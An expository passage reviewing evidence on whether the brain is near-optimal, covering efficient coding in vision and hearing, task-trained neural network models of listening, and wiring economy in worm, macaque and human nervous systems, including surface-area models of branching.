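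That is less impressive than it sounds, because the thresholds don't vary enormously. When the group shuffled them at random among the textures, the median error was usually between 24 and 31 per cent. A stricter shuffle, which allows for the similarity of related thresholds, gave 16 to 22 per cent. The theory still clearly does better than chance.

A further test used symmetry. Flipping the photographs or rotating them by a quarter-turn barely changes the predicted thresholds, and flipping or rotating the textures did not change people's thresholds either. The brain could have treated up and down differently, so this match is a success for the theory.

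The predictions also had consistent errors. People were slightly better than predicted at detecting combinations of two kinds of correlation, relative to single ones, and worse than predicted at detecting the features that vary least in nature. Their thresholds also changed when black and white were swapped. The analysis could not predict this because its processing of the photographs had removed most of the difference between light and dark.

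This is stronger evidence than the shape of V1 receptive fields, because the theory predicted hundreds of numbers with one adjustable constant, and the group had already proposed the rule for simpler textures. But the constant means the test covers only relative sensitivity. A visual system half as sensitive to every texture would fit equally well. The results support the idea that the brain divides its resources among textures efficiently, but they don't show how close its absolute performance is to the limit.

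### Beyond edges

Shan and Cottrell extended efficient coding to later stages of vision by applying their two steps, compression and expansion, a second time. The compressed outputs combined nearby edges of the same orientation, much like the complex cells of V1, which respond to an oriented edge wherever it falls within their field. The expanded outputs resembled neurons in V2, the next visual area. About 24 per cent of these outputs preferred a location but no orientation. Shan and Cottrell point out that an earlier study of 136 V2 neurons in macaques set aside 18 because they showed no preferred orientation. They predict that such neurons help to represent the outlines of objects, and physiologists could test this.

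Passi and colleagues built a much deeper network, with 11 layers. Each layer applies nine fixed filters to the image. Eight are Gabor-like wavelets that detect edges at different angles, and the ninth blurs the image. The layer then uses PCA to compress the results into the combinations that vary most across natural images. The network learns one layer at a time, without labels or any signal about whether its final output is useful.

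Using PCA follows the reasoning of the texture studies, that later stages of vision should prioritize the features that vary most. This objective differs from those of whitening and sparse coding. If theorists can choose a new objective for each stage of vision, "efficient coding" becomes easier to fit to the brain and harder to refute.

The network learned from 10,000 unlabelled photographs. Its early layers responded to edges and colours, and its later ones to textures, shapes and objects. To test whether these features mean anything to people, Passi and colleagues collected the photographs that gave individual outputs of the last layer their highest and lowest values. Participants saw a group of 24 photographs from one extreme and chose which of two other groups matched it. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

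| Network | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Only the last layer trained, without labels | 60% |
| Untrained | 68% |
| All layers trained on 10,000 images, without labels | 87% |
| Trained on about a million labelled images | 96% |

The experiment tests what efficient coding can build from edge filters. It can't show that efficient coding produces V1-like fields, because the filters were built in. The untrained network had the same filters, which may be one reason people matched its features more often than chance. Learning added another 19 percentage points, but only when every layer was trained. The network with only its last layer trained scored low, which shows that PCA alone does not make features recognisable.

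People also responded faster to features that varied more across images, although the relationship was moderate (rank correlation of 0.37). This fits the idea that the brain prioritises variable features. But the matching test measures whether people can recognise what a group of photographs has in common, which they could do even if their brains had learned those features in some other way.

Passi and colleagues therefore used the networks to predict brain scans of people viewing natural scenes. Training without labels greatly improved the predictions for the higher visual areas, compared with the untrained network. Adding training with labels further improved the predictions from the later layers. With 1,000 training images, this combination predicted the scans much better than training with labels alone. With 10,000 images, the two did about equally well, so starting with an efficient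 code helped most when there were few training images.

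## How close is hearing to an optimal code?

Efficient coding also makes predictions about hearing. The cochlea separates frequencies mechanically, using the basilar membrane, a flexible strip that runs most of its length. The strip is narrow and stiff near the entrance and becomes wider and floppier towards the far end. A sound starts a wave that travels along the strip, peaks at a place that depends on the sound's frequency, and then dies out. High notes peak near the entrance and low notes near the far end. Along most of the strip, equal distances correspond to equal ratios of frequency, as on a piano keyboard.

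Hair cells sit on the strip, each with a bundle of fine projections. Vibration bends the bundle, which opens ion channels. Each auditory nerve fibre responds best to a narrow band of frequencies. Up to about 3,000 to 5,000 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second), mammalian fibres also tend to fire at a particular point in the sound wave's cycle, which physiologists call phase locking.

### Faint sounds and thermal noise

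At the threshold of hearing, the human eardrum moves by about a picometre, a hundredth of the diameter of a hydrogen atom, according to *How Exceptional Is the Ear?* (Bergevin, Freeman and Coffin, 2025). If the ear needs a fifth of a second to detect such a sound, about 10⁻¹⁷ joules of energy reaches the eardrum in that time. That is the energy of about 25 photons of blue-green light, so the ear needs roughly as little energy as the eye.

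Photon noise limits the eye in dim light, and the corresponding limit for the ear is the random motion of its parts. Molecules constantly bump into the hair bundles and make them tremble. A bundle with stiffness κ moves by a typical distance of

x = √(kT/κ)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. With a stiffness of 0.001 newtons per metre, x is about 2 nanometres. Experimenters measured 3 to 4 nanometres in exposed bundles from bullfrogs and turtles. At the threshold of hearing, the basilar membrane moves by only about 0.1 nanometres, so thermal motion seems to be at least 20 times as large as the signal.

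This doesn't break any physical law, because the ear can combine many readings. Averaging 400 independent readings, from different hair cells or different moments, would reduce the noise by a factor of 20. Narrow tuning also helps, because thermal motion is spread over many frequencies, and a filter that passes only a pure tone and a small band around it removes most of the noise.

Bergevin and colleagues consider it unclear whether the ear detects signals below the thermal noise. Nobody has measured the thermal motion of hair bundles inside a living mammal's cochlea, and neighbouring structures may change it. They also recall that Bialek once calculated, wrongly, that the ear reaches a limit set by quantum uncertainty. So human hearing is extremely sensitive, but we can't yet quantify how close it comes to the thermal limit in the way we can compare rods with the limit set by photons.

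The ear also amplifies sound before the nerve fibres receive it. In mammals, one type of hair cell contains a protein that turns changes in voltage into force, which appears to boost the membrane's vibration. Healthy ears emit faint sounds of their own, which is evidence that something inside them supplies energy. One theory is that the cochlea works close to a Hopf bifurcation, the point at which a system starts to vibrate by itself. Near this point, a weak vibration of the right frequency produces a large response. Alonso, Gianoli and colleagues (2025), in *Amplification through local critical behavior in the mammalian cochlea*, kept a segment of cochlea working outside the body and found that it operates near this point.

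Amplification may not make fainter sounds detectable, though. In *Physical Limits to Auditory Transduction of Hair-Cell Bundles*, Song, Lee and Ahn (2015) built an artificial hair bundle with active feedback. As the bundle approached the bifurcation, it became more sensitive and more selective for frequency, but the smallest force it could detect stayed the same because the feedback also increased its random motion. Amplification could still help a real ear by making the signal larger relative to noise that enters later, at the synapses.

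The ear's amplifier also helps with loud sounds, because it boosts them less than faint ones. *Fast adaptation of cooperative channels engenders Hopf bifurcations in auditory hair cells* reports that this helps compress a millionfold range of sound amplitudes into a hundredfold range of firing rates.

### Precision in time and in frequency

Narrow tuning has a cost. Tones of 1,000 and 1,010 Hz take a tenth of a second to drift apart by one full cycle, so a filter that separates them has to respond for about that long. Two clicks a hundredth of a second apart would then blur together. The general limit is

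Δt × Δf ≥ 1/(4π)

where Δt is the spread of the filter's response in time and Δf is its spread in frequency, both measured as standard deviations. A filter with a spread of 80 Hz can't have a spread in time of less than 1 millisecond. If it is ten times as selective, the minimum rises to 10 milliseconds.

Engineers have two standard ways to divide this precision between time and frequency. A Fourier transform of successive blocks of sound uses filters with the same bandwidth in hertz at every frequency. A wavelet transform uses filters whose bandwidth grows in proportion to their frequency, so high-frequency filters are precise in time and low-frequency ones are precise in frequency. The bandwidths of auditory nerve fibres also grow with frequency.

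This balance differs between species. Bergevin and colleagues conclude that human ears are more sharply tuned than those of common laboratory animals and about as sharply tuned as those of tigers. No one knows why humans have the balance they do. Efficient coding offers a way to calculate the best balance for an animal from the sounds it hears.

### Filters learned from natural sounds

*Efficient coding of natural sounds* (Lewicki, 2002) applied independent component analysis, the method that produces V1-like filters from photographs, to short stretches of recorded sound. The best filters for animal calls, which have sustained pitches, resembled a Fourier transform. The best filters for environmental sounds, which are often brief, like snapping twigs, resembled wavelets. Only filters fitted to both kinds of sound together had bandwidths that grew with frequency as they do in the cat's auditory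 nerve.

Lewicki's method cut sound into blocks of fixed length, which could split a single event in two. In Smith and Lewicki (2006), in *Efficient auditory coding*, the model instead describes a whole waveform with idealised spikes, each of which marks the time and strength of a brief sound:

x(t) = Σ sᵢφᵢ(t − τᵢ) + error

Here x(t) is the waveform, φᵢ is the shape of the brief sound, τᵢ is when it starts and sᵢ is its strength. To encode a recording, the program finds the shape and starting time that best match it, subtracts that sound, and repeats the search on what is left until the best match is too weak. It then adjusts each shape to capture more of what the code missed. As in sparse coding of images, the aim is to describe the input with few active elements.

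Smith and Lewicki's earlier paper on this method, *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, tested it on speech. The program started with 30 random shapes. As it learned from recordings of single sentences, the shapes became waves that start abruptly and fade gradually. Smith and Lewicki compared them with filters of cat nerve fibres, which physiologists estimate by playing noise and averaging the sound that came just before each spike. Of the 30 learned shapes, 25 had a correlation above 0.8 with a cat filter, and the other five were above 0.5. The learned filters' bandwidths also grew with frequency at about the same rate as the cat's.

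This is a closer match than the one between sparse coding and V1, but it has weaknesses. For each learned shape, Smith and Lewicki picked the most similar fibre from a large collection and lined up the two waves by hand. The abrupt start and gradual fade are also not very distinctive, because anything that resonates, such as a bell, responds to a blow the same way.

The code's efficiency also depends on how much detail it has to preserve. At 10,000 to 20,000 bits a second, it reproduced speech about twice as faithfully as Fourier or wavelet codes. Above 60,000 bits, both were much better than it was.

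The choice of training sounds is another weakness. In the 2006 work, the best match to the cat data came from training on a particular mixture of animal calls, brief environmental sounds such as cracking twigs, and continuous ones such as rain. Nobody has shown that cats evolved among sounds in those proportions, so the proportions could be adjusted to make the theory fit the data.

Speech alone matched the cat's auditory nerve just as well. Vowels have sustained pitches, like animal calls, and many consonants are short and noisy, like environmental sounds. Cats' ears did not evolve to understand speech, and mammalian hearing is much older than language, so the match suggests that speech may have evolved to suit the ear. The early studies used only American English, but Stilp and Assgari (2015), in *Languages across the world are efficiently coded by the auditory system*, extended the analysis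 to other languages and found efficient coding there too, which makes this explanation more plausible. But the way throats and mouths produce sound could also give speech this mixture, regardless of what listeners' ears are like.

The match is poor for more realistic recordings. Terashima and Furukawa (2018), in *Revisiting efficient coding of natural sounds in the environment*, reproduced Lewicki's result with clean recordings of voices. But when they used voices recorded in natural surroundings, or added simulated echoes to clean speech, the best filters were much more sharply tuned than real nerve fibres. Real ears receive echoes, so this is a serious problem for the claim that the cochlea is the most efficient code for natural sound. Terashima and Furukawa ask whether optimising for tasks would explain the ear better than learning from sounds alone.

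### How efficiently do a frog's nerve fibres use their spikes?

Rieke, Bodnar and Bialek (1995), in *Naturalistic stimuli increase the rate and efficiency of information transmission*, measured how much information frogs' auditory nerve fibres convey, which a match between filters doesn't show. They recorded spikes from single fibres while playing either broadband noise, which has similar power over a wide range of frequencies, or sound whose power was distributed across frequencies as in natural sounds such as frog calls.

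They then tried to reconstruct the sound from the spikes by replacing each spike with a fixed waveform and adding the waveforms together. The accuracy of the reconstruction gives a lower bound on the information in the spikes, since a better decoding method might recover more.

| Sound | Bits per second | Bits per spike | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband noise | 46 | 1.4 | About 20% |
| Noise with a call-like spectrum | 133 | 7.8 | About 90% |

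Across fibres, the information rate was two to six times higher for the natural-like sound. The 90 per cent figure is the highest efficiency that Rieke and colleagues report, not an average.

Efficiency here means

information about the sound / entropy of the spike train

The entropy is the most information that spikes with those statistics could carry. If a fibre fires 20 spikes a second at random, and we record only whether each millisecond contains a spike, the entropy is about 141 bits a second. With 10-millisecond windows it is only about 72, so the score depends on how precisely the experimenter times the spikes.

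An efficiency of 90 per cent means that little of the variation in the spikes is noise. The fibre may still convey less than 90 per cent of the information in the sound. For example, a fibre whose spikes depended only on loudness could be 100 per cent efficient and convey nothing about pitch.

The result is good evidence that these fibres suit the frequencies in natural sounds, but it concerns only how power is distributed across frequencies. Real calls also have a characteristic pattern in time. *Coding of Naturalistic Stimuli by Auditory Midbrain Neurons* reports a similar advantage further along the pathway for sounds whose loudness rises and falls as it does in nature.

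### How receptive fields change with loudness

If neurons adapt to the sounds around them, efficient coding should also predict how their receptive fields change. For hearing, a receptive field covers frequency and time:

r(t) = Σ K(f, τ) × S(f, t − τ)

S is the sound's power at frequency f minus its average, K is the neuron's weight for power at that frequency a time τ earlier, and the sum covers all frequencies and delays.

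*Understanding Auditory Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields and Their Changes with Input Statistics* (Zhao and Zhaoping, 2011) treats a sound's power over frequency and time as an image and applies the theory that Atick and others developed for the retina. Power at neighbouring frequencies and moments tends to be similar, like the brightness of neighbouring pixels. So, as in the retina, a neuron should subtract neighbouring inputs when the signal is strong and add them when it is weak. The subtraction gives the neuron's receptive field inhibitory regions. Zhao and Zhaoping also expect neurons to add more and subtract less when the similarity extends over a wider range of frequencies or times.

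Experiments support the direction of these changes. At higher sound levels, receptive fields have more pronounced inhibitory regions in the brainstem of cats, the midbrain of frogs and gerbils, and the songbird equivalent of auditory cortex. Lesica and Grothe had earlier found that background noise makes neurons average over time, as the theory predicts.

The agreement is only qualitative. The theory assumes that neurons respond linearly, that sounds follow bell-curve statistics and that receptive fields are compact. The first assumption often fails in the cortex, where some neurons respond to a weak sound but not to a louder one at the same frequencies. As a stricter test, Zhao and Zhaoping suggest changing the power spectrum of the sounds and checking whether receptive fields change as calculated.

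### Networks trained on everyday listening

Efficient coding is about how well neurons convey sound, but animals need to find out what made a sound and where it came from. For simple tasks, such as telling two tones apart, researchers can calculate how well an ideal observer would do, and people usually do worse. Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, suggest that people fall short because human hearing did not evolve for such artificial tasks. That explanation could account for almost any shortfall, so it needs an independent test.

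Josh McDermott's group at MIT tests how close human hearing is to optimal by training neural networks on everyday listening tasks and then giving them the same laboratory experiments as people. The training rewards correct answers and never uses human responses. If a network succeeds and fails where people do, similar pressure to perform well may have produced those patterns in human hearing.

The group trained networks to judge pitch in speech and music with background noise, using simulated auditory nerve responses as input. *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics* reports that the best networks closely reproduced human judgements. Networks judged pitch unlike people when they were trained on sounds with unnatural spectra or no background noise, or when the simulated nerve had less precise phase locking. Changing the sharpness of cochlear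 tuning had much less effect, so the demands of judging pitch probably don't explain why human tuning is as sharp as it is.

Saddler and McDermott then asked how precise the timing of spikes has to be for other tasks. Their simulated ear had 32,000 nerve fibres. They trained separate networks with phase locking that faded above 3,000, 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz, and averaged the results over ten network designs.

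| Task | Effect of lowering the limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz | Limits that gave the most human-like behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Locating sounds | Average error rose by 6.4 degrees | 1,000 Hz |
| Recognising voices | Accuracy fell by 10.5% | 320, 1,000 and 3,000 Hz, about equally |
| Recognising words | Accuracy fell by 2.1% | 320, 1,000 and 3,000 Hz, about equally |

The auditory nerve conveys precise timing well above 1,000 Hz, but people don't seem to use it to compare the two ears. The networks gained almost nothing from this timing when locating sounds, so a brain that ignores it loses little on that task.

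Other groups have found similar matches. Koumura, Terashima and Furukawa (2023), in *Human-Like Modulation Sensitivity Emerging through Optimization to Natural Sound Recognition*, trained a network to recognise everyday sounds and speech. Its higher layers became about as sensitive as people to rises and falls in loudness, but only if the training sounds had natural patterns of loudness.

The most demanding test so far involves listening to one voice among several. In *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) played a network a sample of one person's voice, then a mixture of voices, and trained it to report the middle word that person spoke in the mixture. The network could strengthen features prominent in the sample, much as attention strengthens the responses of some neurons.

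Like people, the network did better when the competing speaker was of the opposite sex, spoke a foreign language or was in a different place. It also gave the wrong speaker's word under much the same conditions as people. Griffith and colleagues conclude that some of these mistakes are inevitable when voices are similar, so they need not reflect a poor strategy.

The network also predicted two effects that the group then confirmed in people. Moving a competing voice sideways helps listeners much more than moving it up or down. A competing voice also has to move further to help when the target is to one side than when the target is straight ahead.

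The networks' human-like behaviour came partly from their design, not just from training on a natural task. When Griffith and colleagues trained other networks on the same task but removed the mechanism for strengthening features, limited it to one stage or changed where it acted, all of them matched people less well. The researchers had borrowed this mechanism from neuroscience, but they think a large enough network might learn it without help. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants*, a 2025 paper that uses similar networks, also acknowledges that these networks differ from people in some significant ways.

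Matching a trained network doesn't show that human hearing is near-optimal, because training may not find the best solution. In the experiments on the direction of voices, people started at about the network's level and ended up ahead of it. They improved with practice, perhaps by getting used to the room's echoes, while the network could not learn during the experiment.

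## Does the brain use as little wiring as it could?

Unlike efficient coding, which concerns the signals that neurons send, wiring economy concerns the fibres that carry them. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal argued in the late nineteenth century that nervous systems conserve material, time and space. *The neuroanatomical organization of the hypothalamus* traces the modern theory of wiring economy back to this argument.

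Nerve fibre is expensive in several ways. Cells need material and energy to build it, maintain it and send spikes along it. It fills space that an animal could use for more neurons or a smaller head. It also delays signals: at 10 metres a second, a spike takes 10 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres. Theorists usually combine these costs in one formula:

total cost = Σ wᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼᵖ

The sum covers every connected pair of parts, i and j, which may be single neurons or whole brain areas. The distance between them is d, and w is the strength or thickness of the connection. If p and every w are 1, the sum is the total length of wire. If p is 2, a connection twice as long adds four times as much to the sum, which might be realistic if long fibres have to be thicker to carry signals quickly. Nobody knows the right formula. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* multiplies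 distance by strength, but describes the exact biological cost as unresolved.

Suppose four brain areas, A, B, C and D, lie in a row, one unit apart, with links A–C, C–B and B–D. In the order ABCD, the links are 2, 1 and 2 units long, for a total of 5 units of wire. Swapping B and C puts every area next to the ones it connects to and cuts the total to 3. Adding a direct link from A to D then doubles the wire to 6, but a signal from A reaches D in one step instead of three.

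| Order and links | Total length | Total squared length | Steps from A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD, three links | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| ACBD, three links | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ACBD, with A–D added | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| ACDB, with A–D added | 6 | 10 | 1 |

If each wire is counted by the square of its length, the shortcut quadruples the total instead of doubling it. The best layout also changes. Once A and D have a direct link, the orders ACBD and ACDB need the same length of wire, but ACDB has the smaller total of squared lengths.

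A brain can save wire by placing its parts well, by leaving out long connections, or by letting several connections share a fibre that branches near its targets. These are separate problems, and a brain could solve one well and another badly.

### Where to put the parts

The roundworm *C. elegans* is convenient for testing whether a nervous system is laid out to save wire, because it has only 302 neurons, with much the same connections in every worm. Many of these neurons sit in clusters called ganglia. Christopher Cherniak of the University of Maryland used a computer to calculate the wire length for every possible arrangement of 11 ganglia, about 40 million. The real arrangement needed the least wire, as Cherniak, Mokhtarzada and colleagues recount in *Global Optimization of Cerebral Cortex Layout* (2002).

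Few data on connection lengths were available for the mammalian cortex, so Cherniak and colleagues instead counted the pairs of areas that are connected but do not share a border. In the worm, this count predicts wire length poorly for most layouts, but the layouts with the lowest counts also use the least wire.

By this measure, fewer than one in a million alternative arrangements of 17 visual areas beat the real macaque cortex. For 39 sensory areas of the cat's cortex, none of the layouts in three random samples of 100 billion each was better than the real one. A computer chip whose designers had minimised wire length did worse on the same kind of test. About 1.5 in every thousand rearrangements of its 15 central blocks beat the actual design.

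A high rank doesn't mean a layout wastes little wire. There are about 10⁴⁶ ways to arrange 39 areas. If one in a trillion were better than the cat's, there would be 10³⁴ better layouts, but a random sample of 300 billion would probably include none of them. Cherniak and colleagues also wrote a program that improves layouts step by step, and it quickly found some that were better than the cat's.

Their defence is that the 39 areas are only part of a cortex with 57, and part of an optimal layout need not be optimal on its own. In the worm, about 8 per cent of alternatives beat the real arrangement of four neighbouring ganglia, but none beat the arrangement of all 11. In the cat and macaque, too, the real layout ranked higher as the analysis included more areas. This trend makes the defence plausible, but it can't show that the complete cortex has the best layout.

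Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006), in *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, calculated the best positions for 279 individual neurons in the worm. Most of these positions were close to the real ones, but some were far away. Chen and colleagues suggested that the exceptions reflect the way growing fibres find their targets and the special role of command neurons, and they changed their calculation to allow for both.

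In *The Wiring Economy Principle*, Raj and Chen (2011) studied the human brain using MRI scans that trace large bundles of fibres in 14 volunteers. They kept the connections fixed, scattered the brain's regions at random over a sphere, and had a program move the regions to reduce the total wiring. From every starting point, the regions settled into an arrangement much like the real brain's, with the lobes in the right positions relative to each other, though the details within each lobe varied. When Raj and Chen randomly rewired 5 per cent of the connections before running the program, the resemblance disappeared.

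Raj and Chen's result is good evidence that connected regions tend to lie close together. It is weaker evidence that the brain's layout uses the least wire possible, because they measured how closely the program's layout resembled the real one by comparing each region's neighbours. Most connections in a real brain are short, so a program that pulls connected regions together will tend to restore the original neighbours even if the real layout wastes some wire.

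### How much wire could a better layout save?

In *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006) tested how much wire could be saved by rearranging the parts of two nervous systems. They used 95 areas of macaque cortex with 2,402 connections, and 277 worm neurons with 2,105. Their program repeatedly picked three parts at random and exchanged their positions, leaving the connections unchanged. At first it accepted some moves that increased the wire, to avoid getting stuck in a mediocre layout, but it increasingly favoured moves that saved wire. The best layouts it found needed less wire than the real ones, by 32 per cent for the macaque and 48 per cent for the worm.

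When Kaiser and Hilgetag tried every swap of two areas in the macaque cortex, 29 per cent of the swaps saved wire. Random sampling would not have found these savings, because every random rearrangement they tried moved more than 85 of the 95 areas at once and so needed at least 14 per cent more wire than the real cortex.

A brain's layout can use less wire than billions of random layouts even if a third of its wire is unnecessary. Kaiser and Hilgetag scored layouts from 0, for the least wire their program could find, to 1, for the most. Random macaque layouts averaged 0.52, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, so a layout that scored 0.3 would use less wire than practically every random one and still be far from the best.

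The number of parts being rearranged also matters. Moving whole ganglia keeps each worm neuron beside its neighbours, so it cannot correct a single badly placed neuron. In the macaque, an earlier study had found that a group of 11 areas at the front of the brain already had the best possible layout. Kaiser and Hilgetag confirmed that result, but the long connections that make rearrangement worthwhile mostly run between such groups.

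Some of the apparent waste comes from ignoring biological constraints. In the worm, sensory neurons may have to be near sense organs, and motor neurons near muscles. In *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network*, Gushchin and Tang (2015) therefore kept both in place and moved only the 86 interneurons, whose main job is to connect other neurons. The best layout still saved 35 per cent of the wiring length. However, the main calculation set no minimum distance between neurons, so some of that saving may come from packing them impossibly close together.

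The result also depends heavily on the cost formula. Gushchin and Tang repeated the calculation with higher powers of distance. The last column of the table shows how much of the resulting increase comes from arithmetic alone.

| Cost of a connection grows with | Saving in the worm | Saving if every connection were 35% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 35% | 35% |
| Length squared | 64% | 58% |
| Length cubed | 79% | 73% |
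| Length to the fourth power | 86% | 82% |

The same worm can therefore be described as both "35 per cent from optimal" and "86 per cent from optimal". According to Gushchin and Tang, Chen and colleagues got the most realistic positions by using squared distance. This need not contradict the 64 per cent saving, because Chen's group compared positions, and squaring makes a few long connections add a lot to the total even if most neurons are near their best positions. The two groups also held different parts of the worm in place. Chen's group fixed the sense organs and muscles and let all the neurons move.

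In the cortex, the main constraint on rearranging areas is their size. V1 covers about 1,200 square millimetres in a macaque, and some other areas cover about 50. Swapping areas of such different sizes would push all their neighbours out of place. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed swaps only between areas whose sizes differed by no more than 5 per cent, the wiring saving fell from 32 to 12.5 per cent.

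Hayward, Huo and colleagues applied the same method to the brains of 280 people, each divided into 82 regions (*Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics*, 2023). Rearranging the regions reduced the wiring in every brain, by 21.6 per cent on average. When only regions of similar volume could be swapped, the average reduction was 3.4 per cent.

Neither human figure measures how much wiring a real brain could save. The larger one relies on swaps that would not fit in the skull without moving other regions. The smaller one comes from a rule that allows very few swaps (in the macaque, it excluded 96 per cent of them) and ignores layouts in which regions change shape. The human brain's wiring is therefore clearly longer than its connections require, but the excess could be anywhere from a few per cent to more than a fifth.

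Hayward and colleagues suggest that the extra wire has a benefit. They simulated each brain region as an oscillator, with delays that depended on the length of its connections, and tuned the model to match brain scans. With the wire-saving layouts, synchrony between regions varied less over time in 78 per cent of people. They think such variation helps the brain switch between tasks. The simulation is only weak evidence that the extra wire helps, because nobody can scan a rearranged brain to check the results for the wire-saving layouts.

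### Which parts to connect

All these studies kept the brain's connections and moved its parts. A brain that connected only nearby parts could save much more wiring. When Kaiser and Hilgetag left the parts in place but replaced the connections with the same number of the shortest possible ones, the total wiring length fell by up to 90 per cent.

More than 10 per cent of the connections in the real macaque cortex join areas over 40 millimetres apart, and the greatest distance between any two areas is 69 millimetres. Some run directly from the back of the cortex to the front. In the short-range version, a signal has to make that journey through a chain of neighbouring areas, and the average number of steps between areas is significantly higher than in the real cortex.

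Like the link from A to D, these long connections reduce the number of relays a signal passes through, not the distance it travels. The average distance along the shortest route was smaller in the short-range networks. But every relay adds delay and noise, and can lose the signal, because a single synapse fails to release its chemical messenger between 50 and 90 per cent of the time. Kaiser and Hilgetag cite the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that a brain built from imprecise parts should do its calculations in few steps, with many of them in parallel.

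They also report that the real networks come close to the fewest possible steps, but networks with random connections do too. Those scored between 0.01 and 0.02 on a scale where 0 is the shortest average path and 1 is the longest. Almost any network with enough random long links has short paths, so the harder problem is to get short paths without using much wire.

Raj and Chen's results suggest that the human brain is fairly economical with its wiring. With the regions in their real positions, the brain used less wiring than almost any random network with the same connection strengths, even when the random networks also kept each region's total connection strength. Programs designed to find networks that used less wiring succeeded, mainly by replacing links between the two hemispheres with links to regions deep in the brain. But those networks had much longer paths between regions, and some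 fell into two disconnected pieces.

The brain seems to use extra wire to reduce the number of steps signals take. That doesn't prove that it is on the Pareto frontier, where reducing either wire or steps would increase the other. Comparing the brain with random networks, or with networks at the extremes of each measure, doesn't show how much a better compromise could reduce them.

Counting steps is also a crude way to measure what a network can do. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) reports how accurately a model with the fruit fly's measured wiring performs visual tasks. Some randomly rewired versions were more accurate than the original, but they had many more long connections and used much more wire. Versions with the same total wire and the same mix of short and long connections came close to the original but never matched it.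 The fly's wiring is therefore near-optimal for these tasks among the tested networks with that amount of wire, though a network designed for the tasks might do better.

A limited supply of wire can explain a good deal about which parts connect. *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure* describes networks that are as random as possible, given the total length of wire and the number of connections each part has. For parts with few connections, the chance of a link between two of them is roughly proportional to

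e^(−d/d₀)

where d is the distance between them and d₀ sets how quickly links become rarer with distance. The networks match the way connections thin out with distance in real nervous systems, especially in the mouse. But they have the same total wire as the real ones, so the match shows the effect of having a limited budget, whether or not that budget is as small as it could be. For the worm, *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* concludes that minimising wire can't by itself explain which neurons connect, and neither can their developmental ancestry.

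It is also unclear whether connections determine the brain's layout or the other way round. Raj and Chen think that evolution mainly selected a useful set of connections, and that the anatomy follows from the arrangement that needs the least wiring. Xinhua's *Brain shape found to guide neural wiring* (2026) describes a study led by Monash University that starts from the brain's shape instead. Its model assumes that connections are more likely to form between places that support resonant patterns of activity, which depend on the brain's shape much as a drum's vibrations depend on the drum's shape. The model predicts both which parts connect and where the connections run, in species from mice to humans.

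The two accounts explain the same short connections differently. If Raj and Chen are right, regions lie close together because they need to communicate. The Monash group's account implies instead that at least some regions communicate because the shape of the brain made a connection between them likely. In that case, a layout that seems to save wiring could be partly a by-product of how brains grow.

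### How to shape a branch

A single neuron may connect to thousands of others, so it can save wire by branching. Suppose three points form a triangle with sides 1 unit long. Connecting them along two sides takes 2 units of fibre, while connecting each corner to a junction in the middle takes about 1.73 units.

Mathematicians call the shortest branching network a Steiner tree. If fibre is an infinitely thin wire and only its length matters, every junction in the tree must follow three rules:

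- exactly three links meet there
- all three lie in one plane
- the angle between each pair is 120 degrees.

The angles follow from a balance of forces. Three strings that pull equally hard on a knot come to rest at 120 degrees to each other, and moving the knot would increase the strings' total length.

In *Surface optimization governs the local design of physical networks*, Meng, Piazza and colleagues (2026) checked these rules in detailed three-dimensional scans of neurons, blood vessels, tropical trees, corals and the plant arabidopsis. Most junctions joined three links, but in human neurons 17 per cent joined four. The links at a junction often did not lie in one plane. The angles between them varied widely and did not cluster around 120 degrees in any of the networks.

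Older theories tried to improve on minimising the length of fibres by minimising their volume instead, treating each fibre as a simple cylinder. This explains some of the variety in branching angles, because the angles then depend on how thick the branches are. But it still requires junctions to be flat and to have three links.

Meng and colleagues propose that networks minimise their surface area instead:

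S = Σ ∫ dAᵢ, with a circumference of at least w everywhere

Here dAᵢ is a small piece of the surface of link i, and the sum covers all the links, which must join smoothly. Without the minimum circumference, a link could reduce its surface area by narrowing in the middle until nothing could flow through it.

Far from a junction, a fibre's surface area is its length times its circumference, so for fibres of equal thickness, minimising surface area is the same as minimising length. The two theories differ near junctions, where the surfaces have to merge. Calculating the best shape for the merged surface is extremely hard, but Meng and colleagues adapted methods that string theorists had used on an equivalent problem.

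The first of the calculation's two main predictions concerns four endpoints at the corners of a tetrahedron. Thin links should meet in two separate three-way junctions, as in a Steiner tree. As the links get thicker, the junctions should move closer together and merge into one four-way junction when a link's circumference reaches about 83 per cent of the tetrahedron's radius.

The second prediction is that if a branch's circumference is less than about 60 per cent of the main fibre's, the main fibre should continue straight and the branch should stick out at a right angle. Meng and colleagues call such branches sprouts.

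| Network | Junctions that join four links | Sprouts, among junctions with two links of similar thickness |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 17% | 18.4% |
| Fruit fly neurons | 6.5% | 13.8% |
| Human blood vessels | 8.3% | 25.6% |
| Tropical trees | 18% | 12.9% |
| Corals | 8.7% | 52.8% |
| Arabidopsis | 4.6% | 11.2% |

In the human neurons, 3,911 of 4,003 sprouts ended in a synapse. Meng and colleagues think that neurons use sprouts to reach their neighbours with little material.

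Minimizing surface area clearly fits these junctions better than minimizing length does. The surface-area theory also predicts how the angle should change with the thickness of the branch, and the scans broadly agree. This extra test matters because choosing a new quantity to minimize after the old one fails can make a theory too flexible. The thickness ratio at which sprouts give way to ordinary branches should be about 0.6, but it ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 in the six networks.

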